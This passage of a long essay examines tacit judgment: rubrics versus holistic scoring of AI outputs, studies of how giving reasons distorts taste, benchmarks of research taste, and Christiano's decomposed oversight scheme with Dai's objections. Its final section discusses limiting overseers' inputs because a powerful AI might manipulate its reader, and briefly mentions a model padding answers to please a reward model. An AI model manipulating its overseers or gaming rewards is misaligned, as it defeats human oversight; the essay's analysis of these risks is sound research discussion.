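Their own experiment provides little evidence about rubrics, though they report that they first tried a detailed tree of criteria and gave it up. They then had experts explain creative judgments in dialogue and trained a small language model on about 100 of these explanations. On 20 pairs of literary examples, the model's probabilities became more sensitive to the constraints on the text (*p* = 0.041), with no significant change on factual examples. The measure involves no human ratings, so it doesn't show that readers would prefer the trained model's judgments.

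### Criteria that people apply differently

The articulability gap covers only taste that people share, because a model trained on vote totals can't learn what one particular reader likes. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) studied the taste that people don't share. In the study, 28 professional designers, video editors and other creative workers judged AI-generated websites, apps, images and videos. They compared the outputs in pairs, explained their choices, and rated each output on three criteria: whether it followed the instructions, whether they could use it in their work, and whether it looked good.

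Reviewers agreed more about whether an output followed the instructions than about whether it looked good. They scored one advertising image from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. One reviewer called it "editorial and stylish", and another thought it looked cheap. Reviewers mostly agreed about obvious faults such as illegible text, but personal taste mattered more once an image was technically competent.

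The criteria also measured different things. In the last stage of work on advertising images, two AI models scored 4.00 and 4.03 for following instructions, but 3.90 and 2.97 for visual appeal. The average of these scores alone would not show that the second model followed instructions just as well as the first but produced less appealing images.

"Is it visually appealing?" is a short question about a stated criterion, but each professional answers it with their own taste. A magazine that wants its own editor's judgment therefore needs that editor to fill in the rubric. Hopkins and colleagues tested visual work, and agreement about prose might be higher or lower. But their results suggest that averaging readers' judgments will remove part of what makes one editor's magazine different from another's.

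### What rubrics are good for

Developers of language models have good reasons to use rubrics despite these gaps. When a reward model's single score rises, it is hard to see why. With a rubric, a judge scores each criterion and training rewards the language model for the total. If the model starts to pad its answers, developers can see which criterion rewards the padding and change it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, emphasises this transparency and defines a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent".

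Chen and colleagues also report that models trained to meet checklists have consistently done better than models trained on single overall scores. Each checklist divides an instruction into items that a judge can verify one by one. The gains are easiest to explain when the instruction asks for definite things, such as a summary under 200 words that mentions three risks. They don't show that a checklist would work as well for a story whose readers want to be surprised. The survey also cites evidence that complicated reward functions are hard to approximate with fixed rubrics.

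Spangher and colleagues found a similar division. The gap averaged 13% in tasks where people judged an answer to a set problem, and 30% in tasks where they judged a complete work such as a paper, a story or a joke. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the gaps, so it needs confirmation with new tasks.

A developer with a detailed rubric has to decide whether the judge should answer one item at a time or read the whole rubric and give a single verdict. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, expected separate items to bring language models closer to human raters, because each question is simpler. They tested this on student essays and on answers to instructions, measuring how often the model and people put two texts in the same order. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means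 no relation.

On one set of argumentative essays, the result depended on which of two models was the judge. GPT-4o reached 0.44 when it gave an overall score, and 0.47 to 0.55 on five separate criteria when it received examples and judged each criterion in a separate request. Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.58 with an overall score and at most 0.56 on any single criterion. Its rubric for the overall score was detailed and had more examples than a person would normally want to read.

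These figures don't show which method judges an essay better, because overall scores were compared with people's overall scores, and organisation scores with people's organisation scores. A judge could do well on every criterion and still combine the scores badly. But the figures show that a language model can sometimes match people at least as closely on the whole essay as on its separate qualities. Huynh and colleagues found that representative examples and extra context tended to increase agreement, and that simpler prompts did not guarantee it. An editor who wants to pass on a standard may therefore do better to add a few marked stories to the rubric than to divide its questions further.

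## Whether giving reasons changes the judgment

When a magazine gives its editor a rubric, answering the questions may change the editor's opinion of the story. Polanyi described a similar effect in pianists, who may be unable to play while concentrating on their fingers. If the editor's opinion does change, the rubric will record a different judgment from the one the magazine wanted, even if the editor answers honestly.

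In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People still give reasons when asked, but these may be plausible guesses. A wrong guess does little harm if the judgment stays the same, but several experiments suggest that giving reasons often changes it.

### Jams and posters

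Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In popular accounts of the experiment, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who only tasted the jams (Neuroscience Marketing, *Paralysis of Analysis*) and 0.11 for students who also explained their preferences (Culture Making, *Thinking too much about strawberry jam*).

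In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

A student who disagrees with experts about jam may still be right about which jam they enjoy. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore judged students' choices by how satisfied the students were later. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a balloon and two captioned photographs of cats. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the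 others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then picked one to take home while no one was watching. A few weeks later, an experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it.

| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the two paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the three humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
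| Students who took a painting | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction (standard scores) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The students found it easier to say what was good about the humorous posters. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking them as for disliking them, but for the paintings the numbers were nearly equal. An assistant then read each student's written reasons and estimated how much the student liked each poster. For the average student, these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the student's later ratings.

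The other group's ratings suggest that the students had changed their opinions to fit their reasons, so that figure probably overstates how well the reasons captured their taste. Likewise, an editor's rubric scores may closely match a verdict the editor gives right after filling in the rubric, without capturing the editor's usual taste. A fairer test would use verdicts the editor gave without seeing the rubric.

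Wilson and colleagues suggest that the students' original taste returned once they had forgotten their reasons, so those who had switched to a humorous poster came to regret it. The evidence for this is thin. The experimenter reached only six of the students who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster. Students who had given reasons but still taken a painting were also less satisfied than those who had given none (−0.10 compared with 0.23), although under this explanation they had nothing to regret. Wilson and colleagues did not measure what the students thought before they wrote anything.

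Asking an editor "did this move you?" may be safer than asking why. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who concentrated on their feelings, without explaining them, did not change their attitudes the way people who gave reasons did. They also expect giving reasons to do little harm when the obvious reasons are the real ones, as when judging a can opener.

### Describing a face

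Describing something can also make it harder to recognise. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber, and others did an unrelated task. Those who had described him were worse at picking him out of eight photographs, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

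Follow-up studies gave mixed results, so 31 laboratories repeated the experiment, publishing their plan before they collected data (Alogna and colleagues, 2014, *Registered Replication Report*). Zwaan, whose laboratory took part, recalls in *Verbal overshadowing* (2014) that an error in the instructions at first put two of the tasks in the wrong order. The laboratories ended up testing both orders, and the order had a large effect on the results.

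In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes later repeated both versions with six photographs. The table shows the percentage of people who picked the robber when his photograph was among the six.

| | Described the robber | Did not describe him |
|---|---|---|
| **Description straight after the video** | | |
| Original experiment | 49% | 71% |
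| 31 laboratories | 51% | 55% |
| Later experiment with six photographs | 52% | 49% |
| **Description 20 minutes later, just before the photographs** | | |
| Original experiment | 39% | 64% |
| 31 laboratories | 38% | 54% |
| Later experiment with six photographs | 38% | 62% |

The effect of a late description has held up well. But in the large replication, an immediate description had an effect of only four percentage points, and ten of the laboratories found a difference in the opposite direction.

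These percentages could reflect a reluctance to pick anyone rather than worse memory, because the robber was always among the photographs in the original experiments and the large replication. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes therefore showed some participants only innocent faces. People who had described the robber after a delay were worse at telling him from innocent people, but those who had described him immediately were not.

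They suggest that late descriptions do more harm because people have by then forgotten the distinctive details and rely on a description that would fit most of the faces. To test this, they gave descriptions to 128 students who had not seen the video. The students picked the robber out of eight photographs 14% of the time from immediate descriptions and 3% of the time from late ones. Guessing would give about 13%, so even the immediate descriptions conveyed very little about the face, though about half of the people who had seen it could recognise it.

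### Wine and the vocabulary to describe it

Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested whether the harm depends on a person's skill with words. They had 107 adults taste a red wine. Some described it for four minutes while the others solved a crossword. Everyone then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated how sure they were that each was the original.

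The tasters included 39 novices who rarely or never drank red wine, 43 regular drinkers with little or no training, and 25 experts, most of whom had worked in the wine trade. Describing the wine made only the regular drinkers significantly worse at recognising it. When they didn't describe it, they did about as well as the experts, though they averaged only 1.9 out of 4 on a quiz about wine, compared with 3.8 for the experts and 1.1 for the novices. Melcher and Schooler conclude that describing a taste impairs recognition when people can taste much more than they can describe. The experts were able to describe what they tasted, and the novices had little tasting skill that describing could impair.

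The regular drinkers differed from the experts in many ways besides vocabulary. But *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) describes a later experiment in which Melcher and Schooler trained people to recognise mushrooms. Describing a mushroom harmed recognition among people trained only to tell mushrooms apart by sight, and helped those taught concepts for classifying them. *Whom do words hurt?* (Ryan and Schooler, 1998) also found the most harm among people with high perceptual and low verbal ability, though it used school or college grades to measure verbal ability.

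The harm to the wine drinkers also disappeared when they did the task a second time with different wines. Their descriptions hadn't improved, so Melcher and Schooler suggest that the drinkers had changed how they tasted or learned to switch between their words and their memory of the taste. An editor who fills in a rubric every week may adapt in the same way.

### Why words might do this

The simplest explanation is that people who look for words attend to whatever is easiest to name. This fits the poster study, where the students could see the pictures from about three metres away while they wrote, so they did not need to rely on memory. It could also explain an experiment that Chin and Schooler cite, in which describing a car made people worse at recognising a face they had not described. Perhaps describing one thing leaves people looking for nameable features in other things.

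If this is right, giving reasons should change trained critics' judgments less when the qualities they can name are the ones that matter to them. The poster study gives weak support for this. Among students with less training in art, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.6 on average, compared with 7.4 for those who didn't. Among students with more training, the averages were 6.5 and 6.3. But the difference between the less trained and more trained students was not statistically significant. An editor who has read widely but seldom discusses stories might be more like the regular wine drinkers. A long list of small questions would also direct a judge's attention. If it had five questions about plot and none about voice, plot would probably count for more in the overall verdict.

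Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally suggested that describing a face harms recognition because people confuse their memory of the description with their memory of the face. Consistent with this, Chin and Schooler report that the harm was greatest when researchers made people fill 25 lines with description, guessing if necessary. The original memory seems to survive, because Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, point to an experiment in which the harm shrank when people had little time to choose, perhaps because the memory of the face comes to mind before the words do. But many studies have found no link between how good a description is and how well its author recognises the face, which is hard to explain if bad descriptions cause the harm.

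On this account, giving reasons poses little risk to the judgment of an editor who has the manuscript open, because they can reread a page whenever their notes mislead them. The risk is greater for an editor who answers thirty questions from memory, particularly if the form doesn't allow "I don't know". It would again be lower for critics whose vocabulary is precise enough to describe the work accurately.

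A third possibility is that describing a face makes people more cautious because they realise how hard the task is. People who had described the robber were more cautious in all four of the recognition experiments by Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes. But caution can't explain why a late description also made people worse at telling him from the others. An editor who has to justify every acceptance might similarly accept fewer stories without ranking them differently. Training would help only if it made the task feel easier. The added caution would affect grades and decisions to accept or reject, but it should cancel out when an editor compares two stories, as strictness does.

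All three effects may occur together, and the result also depends on how people later use their memory. *When do words hurt?* reports that the demands of the final task can weaken or reverse verbal overshadowing.

### Intuition after the questions

Other psychologists have argued that people decide better when they think explicitly. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports their chosen answer. The researchers had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. Listing reasons on both sides differs from explaining why one likes a poster, because it makes people consider evidence they might have ignored.

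Kahneman's best-known example of combining questions with intuition comes from his time as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been forming a general impression of how well each recruit would do, but these impressions predicted very little. Kahneman instead had them ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and score each trait before moving on to the next. When the interviewers complained that this turned them into robots, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

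The sum of the six scores predicted officers' later ratings of the soldiers much better than the old impressions had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum. He concluded that intuition can add value, but only after the interviewer has collected facts in a disciplined way and scored each trait separately. This approach is often called delayed intuition.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the new method helped. The interviewers asked better questions and also delayed their overall impression, and they might have done equally well with the same facts and no separate scores. The doctors' overall ratings in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease also showed that delaying the overall judgment doesn't always work.

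Kahneman's result is compatible with the poster study because the tasks were different. His interviewers had to learn facts about a stranger, and their questions kept them from relying on a first impression that had predicted little. The students could already see the posters, and their first impressions were probably a good guide to what they would enjoy living with. A scientist assessing a research proposal may be more like the interviewers, since a list of questions can uncover a missing control group or an earlier failure, while an editor choosing a story for its voice is more like the students.

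Whether a changed judgment counts as an improvement also depends on the standard. Delayed intuition is meant to predict outcomes, so it succeeds if the interviewer's opinion changes for the better. A magazine that wants to reproduce its editor's taste would count the same change as an error, similar to the loss of unstated preferences when a model chooses by stated criteria. The magazine can guard against this by recording the editor's verdict before showing them the rubric and again afterwards. If the two differ, asking again a few weeks later would show which one lasts.

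## Research taste

Research taste is the ability to tell, before anyone has done the work, which questions and approaches will be worth the effort. An editor can reread a story after a few weeks and see whether they still agree with their first verdict, but a scientist choosing between two research ideas has no finished work to read.

Research taste differs from the ability to predict citations, because a paper on a fashionable topic may be cited often without teaching anyone much. It also differs from the ability to spot errors, since a study can be free of errors and still not be worth doing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which language models' reviews of papers focused on technical validity and addressed novelty less than experts' reviews did. Skill in execution is also different from taste, since a careful experimenter can spend years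 on a bad idea.

The mathematician Richard Hamming tried to put part of research taste into words in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. He used to ask his colleagues what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel doesn't qualify, despite the enormous consequences it would have, because nobody knows where to start.

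The AI researcher Chris Olah treats taste as something to practise. In one of his *Research Taste Exercises*, a researcher lists some ideas and asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, which is much quicker than trying them out. Because the ratings are short judgments of whole ideas, they can pass on taste that the mentor can't explain, as the chick sexers' corrections did, but they also pass on the mentor's mistakes.

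### One choice divided into short questions

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives an example of a choice between two ideas. A team has trained AI agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers, and the agents do better than systems without this training. The team could now give the agents tools that scientists use, such as ones for following citations and checking how reliable a source is, or it could let human experts approve, revise or redirect the agents' decisions.

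Hamming's advice suggests asking about importance and tractability, and a third useful question is what the team would learn from a failure.

| Short question | What the team can look up | What still needs an expert's intuition |
|---|---|---|
| How much would success matter? | Whether other systems already do this | Whether scientists would then rely on the agents |
| Can the team do it? | The price of citation data and of experts' time | Which obstacle will turn out to be serious |
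| What would a negative result teach? | Whether the experiment can separate the possible causes of failure | Which causes are likely, and whether the answer would change anyone's plans |

The citation tools look more tractable, because the team can test them automatically, while every trial of the other idea takes up experts' time. They also look better on the third question. If the tools don't help, the team can check the agents' records to see whether they used them, whereas if the experts don't help, it may be unclear whether to blame the agents, the experts or the way they worked together. But somebody still has to judge whether human supervision matters enough to outweigh these advantages.

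Adding up the answers would also be a mistake. Suppose time travel scores 10 for importance and 0 for tractability, and a modest project scores 4 and 5. Time travel would rank higher, with a total of 10 against 9. Multiplying the scores is closer to Hamming's view, and gives time travel 0 and the modest project 20.

Trehan and Chopra built 80 pairs of research directions from 19 recent papers. Each pair combined a direction recommended in the paper with one taken from a similar paper. Eight language models saw every pair in both orders and chose the paper's own direction both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, depending on the model. Random guessing would give 25%. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair in only one order chose the paper's own direction in 58 of 95 answers (61.1%), compared with 50% for random guessing.

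These figures measure agreement with the authors, who may have been wrong about what to do next. Agreement also doesn't necessarily require taste. In 80% of the pairs, the authors' direction was worded more like the project description than the other direction was. A program that always picked the closer match would have agreed with the authors more often than any of the models did.

### How far reviewers agree

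If experts disagree about which research is good, no method can match all of them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured this disagreement by sending a sample of papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

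The disagreement rate was only 23% partly because the committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers in 2021. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. Among the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, compared with 77% for random choices. The committees agreed even less about the best work. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

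The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59 in 2021. If their disagreements were random, no method could predict one committee's scores with a correlation above √0.59, or about 0.77, for the same reason as with an editor who rates the same stories twice. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees for another conference, ICLR, and reports that with three reviewers per paper, they disagree at a rate that matches the 2021 experiment.

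Some of the disagreement may reflect lasting differences in taste. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general strictness or generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variance in scores was 1.28 for the quality that reviewers agree on, 0.24 for reviewer strictness and 1.27 for individual opinion. Once strictness is removed, about half of the variation comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share. Hasty reading can't be the whole explanation, because Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a survey in which co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

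Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers give different weights to rigour, clarity, originality and significance. They suggest that reviewers score these separately and that the committee agree on how to combine the scores. This might make decisions more consistent, but they warn that consistent decisions can still be wrong. For example, two committees that judged papers only by their number of references would always agree.

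Cortes and Lawrence also checked the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Answers to a yes-or-no question about whether the paper could have a major impact had a slightly higher correlation with citations (0.16), although the two committees' answers correlated with each other at only 0.27. Among rejected papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers recognise weak papers better than outstanding ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation.

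All of these reviewers had finished papers in front of them. They would probably agree less about ideas that nobody had tried.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by expected citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and period, 83% of them in physics. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. A language model called Scientific Judge read the titles and abstracts, wrote out some reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. Training rewarded correct predictions.

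The table shows the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter version. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
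| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations of biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The training taught the model something that carries over to later years and other fields. But the tests were easier than most real choices. In the main test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other. For the test on reviewers' scores, Tong and colleagues removed papers on which reviewers disagreed, then paired papers from the top tenth with papers from the bottom tenth. The 88.5% therefore doesn't show that the model could settle the cases that divided the NeurIPS committees. GPT-5.4, a general language model without this training, reached 81.6% on the main test.

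A more basic objection is that citations measure attention. In one example, Scientific Judge correctly preferred a paper about an optimisation algorithm to one about generating training data, reasoning that methods for generating data go out of date faster. That reasoning may predict demand well, but it doesn't show that the first paper was the better use of its authors' time. Tong and colleagues also tested pairs of papers linked to the same researcher and pairs on very similar topics, and training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. Author fame and broad topic therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though they accept that other biases in citations may remain.

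Scientific Judge also reads abstracts, which usually report what the researchers found. Somebody choosing between ideas doesn't have this information.

Even if citations were a perfect measure, the result would show that a model can learn taste from comparisons, but not that anyone can explain it. The model writes out reasons, but training rewarded only its final choice, so the reasons may not describe how it decides. Finding out how much of its judgment can be put into words would require testing written criteria on the same pairs, as Spangher and colleagues did for peer review.

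Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up study. The model wrote eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compared each proposal with the other seven. A proposal's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models preferred the larger trained Thinker's proposals to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, so the judge's training on citations accounts for only part of the gain.

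The three evaluators predicted which proposal would get more citations, and nobody carried out any of the proposals. Scientific Thinker may therefore have learned to write abstracts that language models rate as likely to be popular.

### Journals and later research as the standard

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations depend on a journal's prestige and an author's connections, and that reviewers can't see citations when they decide on a paper. Gong et al. trained models to predict a paper's journal tier, out of four, from a short pitch with its research question and theory. The pitch left out methods and results, which makes the task much closer to judging an idea in advance.

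In management research, the best trained model placed 59.2% of 120 pitches in the right tier, compared with 25% for guessing. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members also rated the pitches, about three raters per pitch, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time when it wasn't tied. Eleven leading language models, given instructions based on experts' criteria, averaged 31.1%. Gong and colleagues conclude that tacit standards are lost when people turn them into explicit instructions.

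The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The instructions may have been poor. The trained model had also seen 4,479 pitches labeled by tier, so it could have learned which topics and theories each tier tends to publish. And a journal accepts or rejects a whole paper, so an editor who called an idea excellent may have been right even if the paper ended up in a minor journal because its data were weak.

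*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents anticipate the research that people later chose to do. It explicitly doesn't treat those choices as a measure of merit, since an unusual proposal might be a good idea that everyone missed. To check this, experts compared AI proposals that matched no later human work with human papers that the AI had not anticipated. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed, so a difference in taste probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch between AI proposals and human research.

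*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) turns taste into an explicit formula. It scores papers from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions and adds the scores using fixed weights that are the same in every discipline. The weights come from 998 quantum physics papers and reflect how useful each dimension was for predicting citation impact and journal impact. Those two are also among the seven dimensions, so nobody could calculate the full score for an idea that has not yet become a paper.

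### Ratings before and after the work

The most direct test of research taste is to rate ideas, carry them out and see whether the ratings were right. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by experts and 24 by a language model. Experts had rated all the ideas in an earlier study. Si, Hashimoto and Yang assigned each idea at random to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

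| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before anyone had tried them. Once people had carried them out, the human ideas scored slightly higher, but with so few projects the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, with code of similar quality, so differences in execution probably don't explain why the AI ideas lost their lead.

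The stable averages for human ideas don't show that experts could tell which ideas were good. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. These estimates are rough, so the true correlations could be much higher. The ideas were also harder to rank because they all came from one narrow area of research.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the early ratings were poor. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked, but that if they failed "we don't learn anything substantial from it". This reviewer correctly answered the question about negative results but still couldn't say whether the idea would work. After the work was done, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with simpler methods, high computing costs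 and results that barely improved on existing techniques.

A list of short questions could have covered some of these points in advance, such as which simple method the new one has to beat and whether the plan was affordable. Reviewers liked one AI idea partly because it included ratings by native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model to save time and money. Judging whether the new method would beat the simple one still required intuition or the experiment itself.

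### Judgment during the work

Researchers also need taste after choosing a question, to decide when to change direction and when a result is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

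Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions much like the original authors', so their initial choices weren't obviously bad. But they tested these directions on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as real findings, and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Both agents finished with more than half the money for the model unspent.

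The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all of the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

The agents failed even though they had been told about many of their mistakes. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. None of the reviews recommended acceptance, and they included many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats to their papers and continued in the same direction, because knowing the faults wasn't enough for them to judge whether to repair the study or start again.

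## Rebuilding intuition when each judge sees only a part

So far, everyone who applied criteria or compared works could see the whole of what they were judging. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way of supervising AI in which nobody has to see the whole. Each person answers only simple questions. Decomposition splits anything more complicated into smaller questions, and splits those again until every remaining question is simple enough to answer directly. This repeated splitting is called recursion.

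The idealised version is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions by asking copies of themselves subquestions, and the copies can do the same. HCH can use as many copies as it needs, so if it can't reproduce an editor's judgment, hiring more people won't help.

### An overseer who reads a few words at a time

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much as the time allows, which is enough to judge a whole short story as a magazine editor would. A low-bandwidth overseer may respond only to inputs from a small finite set, and this limit covers both the original question and the answers to subquestions. Christiano wanted the limit because some messages, such as a clever but misleading argument, might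 turn an overseer against the people the overseer is meant to help, and a small set of messages can be checked in advance.

He felt fairly safe with about 10⁸ possible inputs and quite unsafe with around 10³⁰, but was unsure where between them the danger would begin. Picking out one of 10⁸ inputs takes about 27 bits, or yes-or-no choices, and one of 10³⁰ takes about 100. Saunders estimates that this range of bits corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English. The estimate depends on English being predictable. If a message could be any string of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the limit would be two to seven words.

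The limit therefore depends on how unusual a message is as well as on its length. Christiano describes the restricted overseer as able to respond only to the billion most common queries. Those would probably include "The tone is gloomy" but not "The narrator gets more polite as the corpses get closer to home," although an editor might well base a decision on a remark like that.

People can still work on a long text, because a message can refer to texts its reader never opens. The first judge might receive "Which is better, {story 1} or {story 2}?", where each pair of braces stands for a text the judge can pass on without reading.

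Since the set of inputs is finite, somebody could record the overseer's answer to each one in a table and use the table in the overseer's place. At one answer every 30 seconds, a person working full time could fill in roughly 200,000 entries a year, so 10⁸ entries would take 500 people about a year. Filling in 10³⁰ entries would take the world's population hundreds of trillions of years. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many lookups in such a table could accomplish a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

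A table of answers can still contain intuition, because an editor filling it in can reject the phrase "the sky sulked" as overwritten without being able to say why. Christiano thought that if his approach worked well, there was about a 50% chance that it would rest on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and that otherwise it would rest on a messy core learned from people. But the table can't contain a reaction that only a longer passage would produce.

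### Translation and the appeal to outside experts

Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the proposal, suggested translation as an example of what would be lost. Bilingual people have learned from a great many examples how sentences in one language correspond to sentences in the other. They may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If nobody reads the whole sentence, much of that knowledge goes unused.

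Christiano accepted this but proposed to break tasks down anyway, even though translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he concedes more generally that limiting what people read will effectively remove knowledge and know-how that they can only use on large inputs.

He replied that the system doesn't need every human skill as long as it learns to use outside information well, including human expertise. At a magazine, the system could ask an editor who has read both stories. This might produce an excellent decision, but the system would be relying on the editor's judgment without rebuilding it.

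Dai (2018) objects to this reply in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful to a user while keeping the user in control. Dai suggests that people's sense of what this requires may be stored like their knowledge of translation, in the strengths of connections deep inside a large neural network. One could then reach it only by giving the person the kind of input the network learned from. A system that learns from people by showing them small pieces of input would therefore miss much of what they know. If it shows them large pieces, a harmful input may corrupt them, and the system then learns from their corrupted answers. Outside experts have the same problem, because they too must see either small pieces or large ones.

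This dilemma is more serious for some texts than others. A magazine risks very little by letting an editor read a short story from an ordinary writer. The risk is greater if the text comes from a powerful AI that might be trying to manipulate its reader, and Christiano's limit is meant for that case. In the discussion below Dai's essay, Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

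He also sketched how people might translate a sentence without anyone reading all of it. They would first work out the meaning and then express it in the other language. To find the meaning, one person considers every way of cutting the sentence in two and asks others for the most plausible meanings of each half. Another person asks how the two meanings could combine and how plausible each combination is. Others check whether a phrase is an idiom or look for similar phrases in a database. People divide each half in the same way until the pieces are small enough.

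Dai asked Christiano to try this on a subtly ambiguous sentence. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still" and adds that they managed only a few seconds at a time. Christiano's sketch produced the literal reading, that some of these children couldn't sit still. Dai also had in mind a reading in which undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano thought the system would have to go much deeper to find that reading, and wasn't sure it could without a very large database search.

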